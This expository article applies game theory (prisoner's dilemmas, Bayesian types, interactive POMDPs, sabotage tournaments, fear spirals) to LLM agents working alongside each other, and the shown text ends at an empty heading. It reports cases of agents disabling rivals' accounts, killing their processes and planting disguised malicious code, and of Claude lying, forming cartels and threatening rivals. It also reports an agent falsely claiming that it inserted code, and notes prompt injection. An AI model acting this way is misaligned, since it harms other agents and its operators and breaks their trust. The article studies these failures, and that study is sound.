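# Game-theoretic models of cooperation, negotiation and sabotage among AI agents with incomplete information

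## The parts of a game between AI agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and military planners began using it in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers now apply it to LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools or messages to pursue a goal someone has set them. Such agents write code in the same repositories, trade in the same markets and post to the same message boards, and each usually knows only part of what the others want and do. Researchers use game-theoretic models to try to predict when the agents will cooperate or reach an agreement, and when one will damage another's work.

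The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. An action is a single move, while a strategy is a complete plan that specifies the player's action on every occasion when it may have to choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is from that player's point of view. It can reflect consequences other than money, such as winning or feeling guilty.

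### A game with two agents

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, are building separate features but rely on the same test suite, which has begun to fail. Each agent has a limited number of steps. It can contribute, by using some of them to repair the suite, or withhold, by using all of them on its own feature. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

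| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the strategy that earns a player the most against a particular choice by the others. If B contributes, A earns 3 by contributing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A earns 0 by contributing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is therefore A's best reply whatever B does, and game theorists say that it strictly dominates contributing. This remains true when A is unsure what B will do. If B contributes with probability q, A earns 3q on average by contributing and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by withholding, so withholding earns 1 + q more. The same holds for B, so both withhold and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had contributed.

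The pair "withhold, withhold" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one agent switched to contributing, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. "Contribute, contribute" is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than another outcome, as it is here, where each agent gets 1 instead of 3.

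This is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs: temptation (here 5) above reward (3), above punishment (1), above the sucker's payoff (0). The entry notes that the argument for withholding requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so the dilemma remains even when the partner's goals are hidden. It also notes that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can end up with less of what they are pursuing. This includes an agent that faithfully serves its own user.

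The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when the same agents play repeatedly. Two agents that took turns exploiting each other would average (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each earns if both always contribute. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and they did not settle into constant defection. John Nash replied that this was not evidence about what is rational in a single round, because repeating the game makes it a different game.

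### A partner of unknown type

Unlike in the game above, A usually needs to know what B wants in order to choose well, but for a long time theorists had no tractable way to model a player who lacks this knowledge. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress. A's choice depends on what A expects B's payoffs to be, but also on what A thinks B expects A's payoffs to be, and so on.

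Harsanyi replaced the puzzle with an equivalent game in which chance draws a type for each player before anyone moves. A type is the set of private facts that determine how a player will act: its payoffs, its resources, and what it knows about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities that governed the draw. A player uses these to form its beliefs, which are the probabilities it assigns to what it cannot see. Every player now knows the rules and is unsure only of how the chance move came out. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which theorists already knew how to analyse. The sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (Harsanyi, 1968), showed that any Nash equilibrium of the new game yields what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of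 the original one.

Let B be an ordinary agent with probability 1 − p and a saboteur with probability p, a saboteur being an agent whose goals, or whose corruption by an outsider, make it work against the others. In the contribute-or-withhold game p makes no difference, since A withholds whatever it believes. So give A a decision in which trust matters. B has offered to write a module, and A can build on it unseen or write its own. Building on sound code earns A 3, building on sabotaged code costs it 3, and working alone earns 1. An ordinary B does best by delivering sound code. A saboteur's payoff is the negative of A's, so it plants a flaw. A's expected payoff from building on the module is

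3(1 − p) − 3p = 3 − 6p,

which beats the safe payoff of 1 whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.1, building on the module is worth 2.4 and A should trust B; at p = 0.4 it is worth 0.6 and A should not. For p below a third, the equilibrium is "A builds, the ordinary type delivers sound code, the saboteur type plants a flaw". B's strategy now assigns an action to each type that B might have been, and no type gains by departing from it. Higher stakes move the threshold: if sabotaged code cost A 17 instead of 3, A should trust B only when p is below one in ten.

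The weak point in applying this to AI agents is that it is unclear where p would come from. Harsanyi's main model assumes that all players know the odds of the lottery, though he later extended it to players whose beliefs cannot be derived from one shared set of odds. An operator who deploys an agent among unfamiliar agents has no obvious frequency to look up, and a threshold of one third is of little use if the operator's estimate of p ranges from 0.01 to 0.5.

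### Fault, defection and sabotage

Estimating p from experience is harder still because most problems between agents are not sabotage. A fault is a harmful outcome that nobody chose. Defection is taking a private gain at the group's expense, without wanting to harm anyone. Sabotage is an action chosen because it lowers another agent's output or payoff.

Faults are common when AI agents share a codebase. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents compatible features to build in overlapping code. While working in separate copies of the repository, the agents could exchange messages. Their code was then merged and tested for both features. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said exactly where its code would go. A then edited the file as though B's code would never exist, and the merge failed. Neither agent had a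 reason to want the merge to fail, since both would then fail the task. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features itself.

The clearest case of defection comes from software infrastructure. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000. An agent that asks more often gets a better place in the queue whatever the others do, so it has a reason to flood the system even if it means them no harm. When all the agents do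 this, almost nothing gets through. The queue can therefore be read as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, though Anthropic does not describe it in these terms.

The same report describes a case of sabotage in which Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same backend, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing processes in a loop, and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's. The sabotage was deliberate, and each attacker benefited directly from its rivals' failure because only one language could win.

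Mistakes, self-interested defection and sabotage can look alike from outside. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% to agents that did not do what they had promised. In one run, an agent reported that it had inserted a piece of code, but the code was missing after the merge. Its partner could not inspect the other branch, so it could not have told an honest mistake from a deliberate lie. Defection and sabotage can also look the same in the contribute-or-withhold game, where a saboteur withholds to lower A's payoff and an ordinary self-interested agent withholds to raise its own. Telling them apart requires changing the payoffs. If withholding no longer gives the higher payoff, a defector stops withholding, while a saboteur may accept a loss to continue. An agent that made a mistake does not respond to the change in payoffs and needs better checks.

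Agents can create hostility by mistaking conflicting orders for malice. In the backend experiment, the agents first interfered with each other because their orders conflicted. They quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and began to interfere deliberately in retaliation.

### LLM agents as players

Unlike the payoffs in a textbook game, an LLM agent's payoffs are not written down. The prompt states a goal, and training supplies everything the prompt leaves out, such as how literally to read the instruction, what is worth breaking to carry it out, and when to stop and ask. The prompt alone therefore does not determine how the game goes. Under the same conflicting orders, 98% of the runs with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These figures don't show whether Mythos 5 has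 different payoffs or is better at foreseeing where a fight leads, though Anthropic suspects that foresight is at least part of the explanation.

An agent's choices in simple games may not reveal its payoffs. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments in which models such as GPT-4 often missed the best action in two-by-two games and were swayed by how the experimenters described the game. Those models are long out of date and their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the problem of interpretation remains. If an agent's choice changes while the stated payoffs stay the same, either those were never its real payoffs or it is not choosing best replies, and the choice alone does not show which.

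Many of an agent's moves are messages. The agents that Khatua and colleagues tested spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which are cheap talk because they take almost no effort to send and bind nobody. Still, runs in which an agent sent a plan in its very first turn produced merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other runs, although having a message channel at all did not significantly raise the share of tasks completed. A modeller cannot list every possible sentence in a table of actions, so the usual remedy is to sort messages into a few kinds, such as promises, questions and threats. The model's predictions then depend partly on how the messages are sorted.

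Finally, many of the players may be copies of one model, and copies may make the same choice. In an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. The idea that one player changes its strategy while the others keep theirs fits such a group badly.

### Malinovskiy's combined scheme

*Advanced Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Multi-Agent AI Challenges* (Malinovskiy, preprint, June 2025) tries to combine all of this in a single framework. It starts from an ordinary payoff uᵢ(a) for agent i, where a is the list of all agents' actions, and extends it in several ways.

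Repetition enters as a discounted sum over rounds,

Uᵢ = uᵢ(a¹) + δuᵢ(a²) + δ²uᵢ(a³) + …,

where the discount factor δ is the weight that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, three rounds at a payoff of 3 are worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. Each agent also has a private type, and the others revise their beliefs about it after every action they observe. Language enters as an added term, ũᵢ = uᵢ(a) + fᵢ(ℓ), where ℓ is the list of labels that the agents attach to what they do. For groups, Malinovskiy takes the coalition value v(S), the total payoff that a set S of agents can secure by working together, and subtracts a sabotage cost when S has a malicious member:

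ṽ(S) = v(S) − c(S).

A five-step procedure combines these parts. The analyst classifies the situation, specifies the payoffs, picks an equilibrium concept, computes an approximate solution (by reinforcement learning, for instance), and then tests the result and revises. Two numerical examples accompany the procedure. In the first, a chat moderator faces disguised adversaries, and in the second, one of five subsystems is malicious.

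Malinovskiy's single-author paper is a sketch, and its results can't be relied on. The figures meant to show the simulation are captioned "Placeholder figure," and the proof sketches mentioned in the abstract are missing from the text. The sample code calls undefined functions, picks every action at random instead of using what the agents have learned, and runs a loop with no exit condition. Of the 28 references, 15 are to Malinovskiy's own work, most of it on subjects such as video streaming and freight.

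Each ingredient has an older and stronger literature. In his comments on Flood's draft, Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length and described a strategy that sustains cooperation in games of indefinite length. The types and beliefs come from Harsanyi. Coalition values go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. The language term is the newest ingredient, but it also has a predecessor, which Malinovskiy cites, in a 2024 article on language-based game theory in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*.

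Joining these parts would have been the scheme's new contribution, but it is the least developed. The cost c(S) is a fixed deduction that doesn't depend on any choice by the malicious member, so the formula can't be used to work out when a saboteur would act and when it would hold back, although Malinovskiy remarks in passing that it might wait for a larger payoff. The coalition's value also doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs in any formula. The obvious first step would be to weight the cost by the probability p that a saboteur is present, giving v(S) − p·c(S), but this still leaves out how p should change as the group watches its members work.

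## What each agent can observe and infer

When A decided whether to build on B's module, it was unsure of only one thing, B's type, and it chose only once. Agents that share a codebase act again and again, and after each action they see only part of what has changed. The usual model for this situation is the partially observable stochastic game, which Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define by its parts:

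- a set of agents;
- a set of states, with the probability that the game starts in each;
- the actions open to each agent i;
- the signals, or observations, that each agent might receive;
- probabilities P(s′, o | s, a) that the state moves from s to s′ and the agents receive the signals o when they take the actions a;
- a payoff Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent.

All agents act simultaneously in each round. The state then changes, and each agent receives its own payoff and signal. With a single agent, the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty.

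### One round of play

Suppose A and B share a library that is either sound or broken, and A starts out 90% sure it is sound. A spends the round on its own feature and finishes by running a quick test. Meanwhile, B edits the library with probability 0.5, and an edit breaks a sound library with probability 0.2. A cannot see whether B edited the library, and nobody repairs a broken one.

A first works out what the round has probably done to the library. It is still sound with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.81, and broken with probability 0.19. Then the test fails. If the test fails 80% of the time on a broken library and 10% of the time on a sound one, Bayes' rule gives

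Pr(broken | test fails) = (0.19 × 0.8) / (0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.1) = 0.152 / 0.233 ≈ 0.65.

If the test had passed, the probability would have dropped to 0.05. In general, A's new belief b′ follows from its old belief b by

b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) · Pr(a_B) · P(s′, o_A | s, a_A, a_B),

where the sum runs over every earlier state s and every action a_B that B might have taken. The sign ∝ means that A rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If B's habits stay the same, A can carry the 0.65 into the next round and forget how it got there.

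### State, actions, types and existence

A can also use the failed test to infer what B did. Edits sometimes break the library, so the failure raises the probability that B made one from 0.5 to 0.64. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) relies on inferences of this kind. It assumes that agents can sense the effects of each other's actions, but not that they can see the actions themselves.

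A can include B's type in the same calculation. A splits "broken" into "broken, and B is an ordinary agent" and "broken, and B is a saboteur", splits "sound" the same way, and updates all four probabilities. If saboteurs break the library more often than ordinary agents do, a failed test makes it more likely that B is a saboteur.

An agent whose existence A does not suspect is harder to allow for, because A's formula has no term for B. As Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out, a POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the environment. Here this noise would be a fixed rate at which the library breaks by itself. A might estimate the rate well and still never learn that the breakages depend on A's own actions.

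### A reverted change

A missing hypothesis can also distort A's beliefs about the possibilities it does consider. Suppose A finds its latest change reverted. Its priors are 0.6 for a machine fault that sometimes restores old files, 0.1 for a hostile agent, and 0.3 for an agent whose orders conflict with A's.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a revert | Prior × chance | Posterior | Posterior without conflicting orders |
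|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fault | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.375 |
| Hostile agent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.625 |
| Conflicting orders | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | not considered |

The products add up to 0.23, so the posterior probability of hostility is 0.05 / 0.23 ≈ 0.22. The revert has doubled A's suspicion, but conflicting orders are still three times as likely as hostility, because a revert is equally likely under both. To tell them apart, A needs a signal that is more likely under one than the other. For example, A could leave a note stating its own orders and see how the other agent responds.

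Suppose A never considers that another agent might have conflicting orders, which amounts to giving that explanation a prior of zero. The remaining priors, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.857 and 0.143, and the posterior for hostility is about 0.63. An agent that retaliates whenever hostility is more likely than not would retaliate at 0.63 but not at 0.22, even though the evidence is the same. More evidence cannot correct the omission, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. But if A gives conflicting orders a prior of just 0.06 and shrinks the others in proportion, the posterior for hostility falls to 0.49, and the agent does not retaliate.

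The Claude agents that fought over one backend may have made this mistake when they concluded that the others were hostile. But Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether they overlooked the possibility of conflicting orders or considered it and thought it unlikely.

### Beliefs about beliefs

B's actions depend on B's beliefs, so A may need beliefs about B's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's location is reset at random for the next round. Doors creak when they open, and a listener correctly identifies whether the other agent opened one, and which, 90% of the time.

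When A plays alone, it should not open a door after one growl. Its belief that the tiger is on the side of the growl is then 0.85, so opening the other door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the same side raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7.

Suppose B is also playing, and A hears a creak along with the second growl. If B opened a door, the first growl is out of date. If A models B as noise that opens each door 10% of the time, a rate Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use in one comparison, then the creak makes it about 70% likely that B opened a door. A's belief about the tiger drops to just under 0.90. Opening a door now has an expected payoff of −1.4, so A does better to listen again, which has a payoff of −1.

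A can improve on this by considering what B knew. If B started with no information and has the same payoffs as A, it had heard only one growl when it made its second move, which is not enough to justify opening a door. The creak must then have been a false alarm, so A's belief returns to 0.97 and A should open the door.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the general model an interactive POMDP. Agent A has beliefs about pairs (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of B that can include B's own beliefs. After each round, A uses each model to predict what B did, then works out how the physical state changed, what B may have seen and how B's beliefs changed. A weights each result by how likely it makes the signal A received. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, as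 A did when it dismissed the creak. A level-2 agent considers what B thinks A believes, and so on.

The model assumes that an agent's beliefs and goals change only through what it observes, never directly through another agent's actions. This assumption is doubtful for LLM agents, which can treat text as an instruction as well as evidence. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies networks of LLM agents that an attacker can subvert through prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the agents read. If that can happen, A has to consider that B's type may have changed since the last round.

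### The cost of exact solutions

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if A considers M models at each of l levels of nested beliefs, solving the game requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which can be very hard to solve by itself. With unlimited nesting, a computer can only approach the answer.

The problem remains hard even when all the agents share one payoff. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and fewer rounds than states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. Complexity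 theorists also believe, though they haven't proved, that the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The proof shows that the difficulty comes from each agent seeing only part of the situation. It uses a game in which each agent privately learns one location on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it. Rules specify which tiles may lie side by side, and the team loses if its two answers break them. A single agent that saw both locations would only have to find two tiles that fit, but two agents that each see one location can be sure not to lose only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding such a tiling is a known NEXP-complete problem.

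Even small cases are difficult because a plan must specify an action after every possible sequence of signals. With two actions and two signals, an agent has 128 possible plans for three rounds, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested a game of this size, in which two transmitters shared one channel. On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a program that kept every plan ran out of memory after three rounds. A program that discarded plans the agents could never need completed four. Today's machines have far more memory, but each extra round roughly squares the number of plans.

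Approximate methods make the calculation manageable by leaving something out. An agent that stops at a fixed level of nesting can mispredict an opponent that reasons more deeply. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of states and models, which reduces the work of updating beliefs but not the number of plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes the opposite trade-off in interactive point-based value iteration, which copes better with long histories but whose beliefs grow exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, replace the long game with a series of small Bayesian games. This loses look-ahead and yields plans that are only locally optimal, so a very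 different plan might do better. Losing look-ahead is especially risky when a partner may be a saboteur that behaves well for many rounds before it acts.

LLM agents generally run none of these procedures. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) notes that many keep a record of the interaction and leave the language model to infer the state each time it acts. An operator therefore has no explicit belief, such as 0.22, to inspect. Still, current models can follow nested beliefs when prompted. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models build up each perspective step by step, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 reached 100% accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of questions about beliefs about beliefs. Answering such questions is easier than noticing during a task that a partner lacks a fact and needs to hear it.

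### Failure to pool private facts

Hidden-profile experiments, which psychologists devised in the 1980s to study human groups, test whether agents pool what they know. The facts known to every member favour a wrong answer, while the facts known to only one member favour the right one, so the group succeeds only if its members share their information.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported such an experiment, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and Anthropic counted how often a majority picked the better one over 400 episodes per model. Single agents given all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time. Groups built on Mythos 5 scored about 85%, but groups built on the other models scored only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

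These failures could arise because agents do not mention their private facts or because the others ignore them. Anthropic's scores do not distinguish between these causes, but an earlier benchmark does. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 tasks and found that groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. On 18 of the tasks, they then made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents did not share what they knew.

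Asking for the facts worked less well. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 23.3% accuracy by default, 36.7% when told that members might hold different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Longer discussions did not reliably help, as accuracy fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Human groups showed the same weakness on these tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Li and colleagues also report that larger groups of agents do worse, but this is less certain because the results for five or more agents rest on only five tasks per group size, and groups of six beat groups of five.

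Structuring the discussion helps much more. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong before anyone voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80%. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller to choose who speaks next and what to ask for, such as a new fact from the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, average accuracy on the same benchmark was 26% when agents spoke in fixed turns and 83% with the best controller. Newer models also did poorly with fixed turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43%, compared with 95% when every agent had all the facts. However, the controller relies on each agent to report its beliefs honestly, which a saboteur would have no reason to do.

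The agents in all of these experiments wanted the same outcome and had nothing to gain by withholding facts. A model that assumes teams pool their private signals will therefore be too optimistic about many LLM agents. The results also make silence weak evidence of sabotage. If ordinary agents fail to mention a decisive fact at least half the time, a saboteur that never mentions one is at most twice as likely as an ordinary agent to stay silent. If the prior probability that an agent is a saboteur is 0.1, one such silence would raise it to at most about 0.18.

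## Why one agent would sabotage another

The agents in the hidden-profile experiments all wanted the same result, so none had a reason to make another fail. An agent can acquire such a reason in three ways: it may compete for a prize that only one agent can win, gain directly from another's loss, or expect an attack and decide to strike first. Each case has its own model, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

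### Rivalry for a prize

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when workers' rewards depend on how they compare with one another, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, use a version that is simple enough to solve by hand. Three agents compete. The one with the highest output receives a winner's prize M, and the other two receive a smaller prize m. Each agent i chooses a level of effort e, which raises its own output, and a level of sabotage s, which lowers the output of both rivals:

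yᵢ = eᵢ − (the other two agents' sabotage) + luck.

Luck is equally likely to take any value between −60 and 60. Effort costs e²/70 and sabotage costs s²/20. Writing Δ for the prize gap M − m, an agent's expected payoff is

m + Pr(win) · Δ − e²/70 − s²/20.

An agent should increase each activity until one more unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. This gives two first-order conditions:

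Δ · ∂Pr(win)/∂e = e/35

Δ · ∂Pr(win)/∂s = s/10

When all three agents behave alike, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 1/120, because the range of luck is 120 units wide. One more unit of sabotage raises it by the same amount, since pulling both rivals down by a unit does as much for an agent's rank as moving up by a unit. Substituting 1/120 into both conditions gives

e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

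A gap of 60 produces 17.5 units of effort and 5 of sabotage, and a gap of 120 produces 35 and 10. At the larger gap, sabotage by its two rivals cancels 20 of each agent's 35 units of effort. No agent gains an advantage, because each still wins a third of the time.

Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the model on students, who played 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. Both effort and sabotage rose with the prize gap, as predicted. The model does not predict two other results. Sabotage fell when the instructions called it "sabotage" instead of using a neutral label, and it also fell when the group could chat, partly because players agreed on equal prizes.

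Narrowing the gap reduces sabotage but also weakens the incentive to work, as Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) point out in *Sabotage in Contests*. In the example, halving the gap halves both sabotage and effort. Raising the cost of sabotage avoids this problem. If that cost doubles to s²/10, sabotage falls to Δ/24 and effort stays the same. For software agents, the cost depends largely on permissions, since an agent with administrator rights can lock out a rival with little work.

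Removing the prize may not prevent sabotage. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment in which people on a fixed wage saw how they ranked against others and could pay to damage others' performance. Some did so, although their rank earned them nothing. The survey also finds that contestants mostly target the most able rival, which can discourage the best contestants from working hard or taking part.

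Training could create similar rivalry among AI agents. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that rewarding each agent for its apparent contribution to a group's work encourages agents to claim undue credit and hide their work from others. Training them to compete could have worse effects. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude on business tasks and training it to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

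### Malice

A contestant in a tournament harms its rivals to win, but a malicious agent gains from the harm itself. Chowdhury and Gürtler reserve the word "sabotage" for harm that brings the saboteur a material benefit, and call harm that brings none "nastiness". An LLM agent can be malicious in this sense without hostile training, because prompt injection may replace its goals with an outsider's.

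Suppose agent B's payoff is x_B − αx_A, where x_A and x_B are what the two agents earn and α is the weight B puts on A's loss. If B cooperates on a joint project, each agent earns 3. If B sabotages the project, A earns −3 and B earns 0. Cooperation is then worth 3 − 3α to B and sabotage is worth 3α, so B sabotages when α is above one half.

The operator might try to prevent this by paying each agent a bonus R if the project succeeds. Cooperation is now worth (3 + R)(1 − α), and B sabotages the project when

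α > (3 + R) / (6 + R).

A bonus of 10 raises the threshold to 0.81, but even a much larger bonus would leave it below 1. An agent that cares about A's loss at least as much as its own gain will therefore sabotage the project however large the shared bonus is. If B cares only about A's loss, the bonus makes sabotage more attractive, because A stands to lose 16 instead of 6.

Paying the bonus to B alone could still work if B puts some weight on its own earnings. It does nothing if an attacker controls B and has no use for the money. The operator then has to limit what B can do or remove it from the project.

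### Fear of attack

An agent with no hostile aims may attack because it expects to be attacked. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

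The following payoffs describe two agents in this position, with A's payoff first.

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let q be the probability that B attacks. A earns 4(1 − q) on average by refraining and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q by attacking. Refraining is at least as good when

4 − 4q ≥ 3 − q, or q ≤ 1/3.

At q = 0.2, refraining earns 3.2 and attacking 2.8. At q = 0.5, refraining earns 2 and attacking 2.5.

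Theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two equilibria in which the agents do not randomise, one where both refrain and one where both attack. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is certain its partner will refrain has no reason to attack.

### How a few hostile agents can start a general fight

Even if only 5% of agents are hostile, q may exceed the threshold of one third, because it also includes peaceful agents that attack out of fear. The number of these agents depends on what they expect one another to do.

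Baliga and Sjöström study this problem in a game in which each of two players decides whether to acquire weapons without knowing how costly the other would find it. On the scale of the table above, an agent earns 4 if both refrain and 0 if it refrains and the other attacks. If it attacks, it earns 4 − c when the other also attacks and 4 − c + μ when the other refrains. Here c is the agent's private cost of attacking and μ is the extra gain from attacking alone. The table corresponds to c = 2 and μ = 1. An agent attacks when

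c < μ + (4 − μ)q.

Suppose μ is 0.16 and an agent's cost c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3.2. The hostile types are the 5% of agents with costs below 0.16, who attack whatever they expect. Knowing that at least 5% will attack, any agent with a cost below 0.16 + 3.84 × 0.05 = 0.352 also attacks, which raises the share to 11%. Agents with costs up to 0.58 then attack too, which raises it to 18%. Repeating the step gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Everyone attacks, although 95% of the agents would have preferred that nobody did. If the hostile share is only 1%, everyone still attacks, but the chain takes fourteen steps instead of eight.

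Whether fear spreads this far depends on how costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the share of agents with costs below c, and d the loss from refraining while the other attacks, which is 4 here. Baliga and Sjöström prove that universal attack is the only equilibrium, however rare hostile agents are, if F(c) · d ≥ c at every possible cost. At a cost of 2, for example, the condition requires F(c) to be at least 50%, and here it is 62.5%. If low costs are less common, fear can stop spreading before every agent attacks. With F(c) = (c/3.2)² and μ raised to about 0.72 to keep 5% of agents hostile, there is an equilibrium in which only about 12% attack.

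The result also requires both sides to be uncertain. If everyone knows one player's costs, the fear cannot spread this way, so it may help if even one agent can prove what its orders are. An outsider may want the fear to spread, and in later work Baliga and Sjöström examine how a third party can manipulate such a conflict. In a shared codebase, a hostile agent might do this by making its sabotage look like another agent's work.

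### When talk prevents an attack

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which cheap talk works, provided that hostile types are rare. The difficulty is that every agent wants the other to refrain, whatever it plans to do itself, so a hostile agent would promise peace too. They show that a fight would still be certain if the more aggressive agents simply announced themselves and the others promised peace. The equilibrium instead divides the agents into three groups by their cost of attacking, and each agent sends one of two messages, "Dove" or "Hawk". Solving their equations for the example with 5% hostile agents gives the shares below.

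| Type | Share of agents | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | 19% | Dove | Always attacks |
| Fairly tough | 17% | Hawk | Refrains only if the other also says Hawk |
| Normal (highest costs) | 64% | Dove | Refrains unless the other says Hawk |

Very tough agents say "Dove" to appear peaceful, so that they can attack a partner that refrains. Fairly tough agents care most about matching the other's action, and saying "Hawk" guarantees that they will. Normal agents say "Dove" because a threat would involve them in more fights. When two agents both say "Dove", each knows that the other is not fairly tough, so fear of very tough agents can no longer spread through fairly tough agents to normal ones.

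In the example, both agents refrain 44% of the time, but they would never do so without messages. This rises to 65% when 1% of agents are hostile and 86% when 0.1% are. Talk can therefore bring the chance of a fight close to zero, but only if hostile agents are very rare. No cheap-talk equilibrium can completely protect normal agents from very tough ones.

Talk does not help if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player then wants to attack even when it trusts the other. It also fails if the danger comes from false alarms rather than uncertainty about what the other wants. Even when talk can help, there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. The theorem proves that useful talk is possible, but it gives little reason to expect LLM agents to discover this code of hawks and doves by themselves.

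### Three agents with incompatible orders

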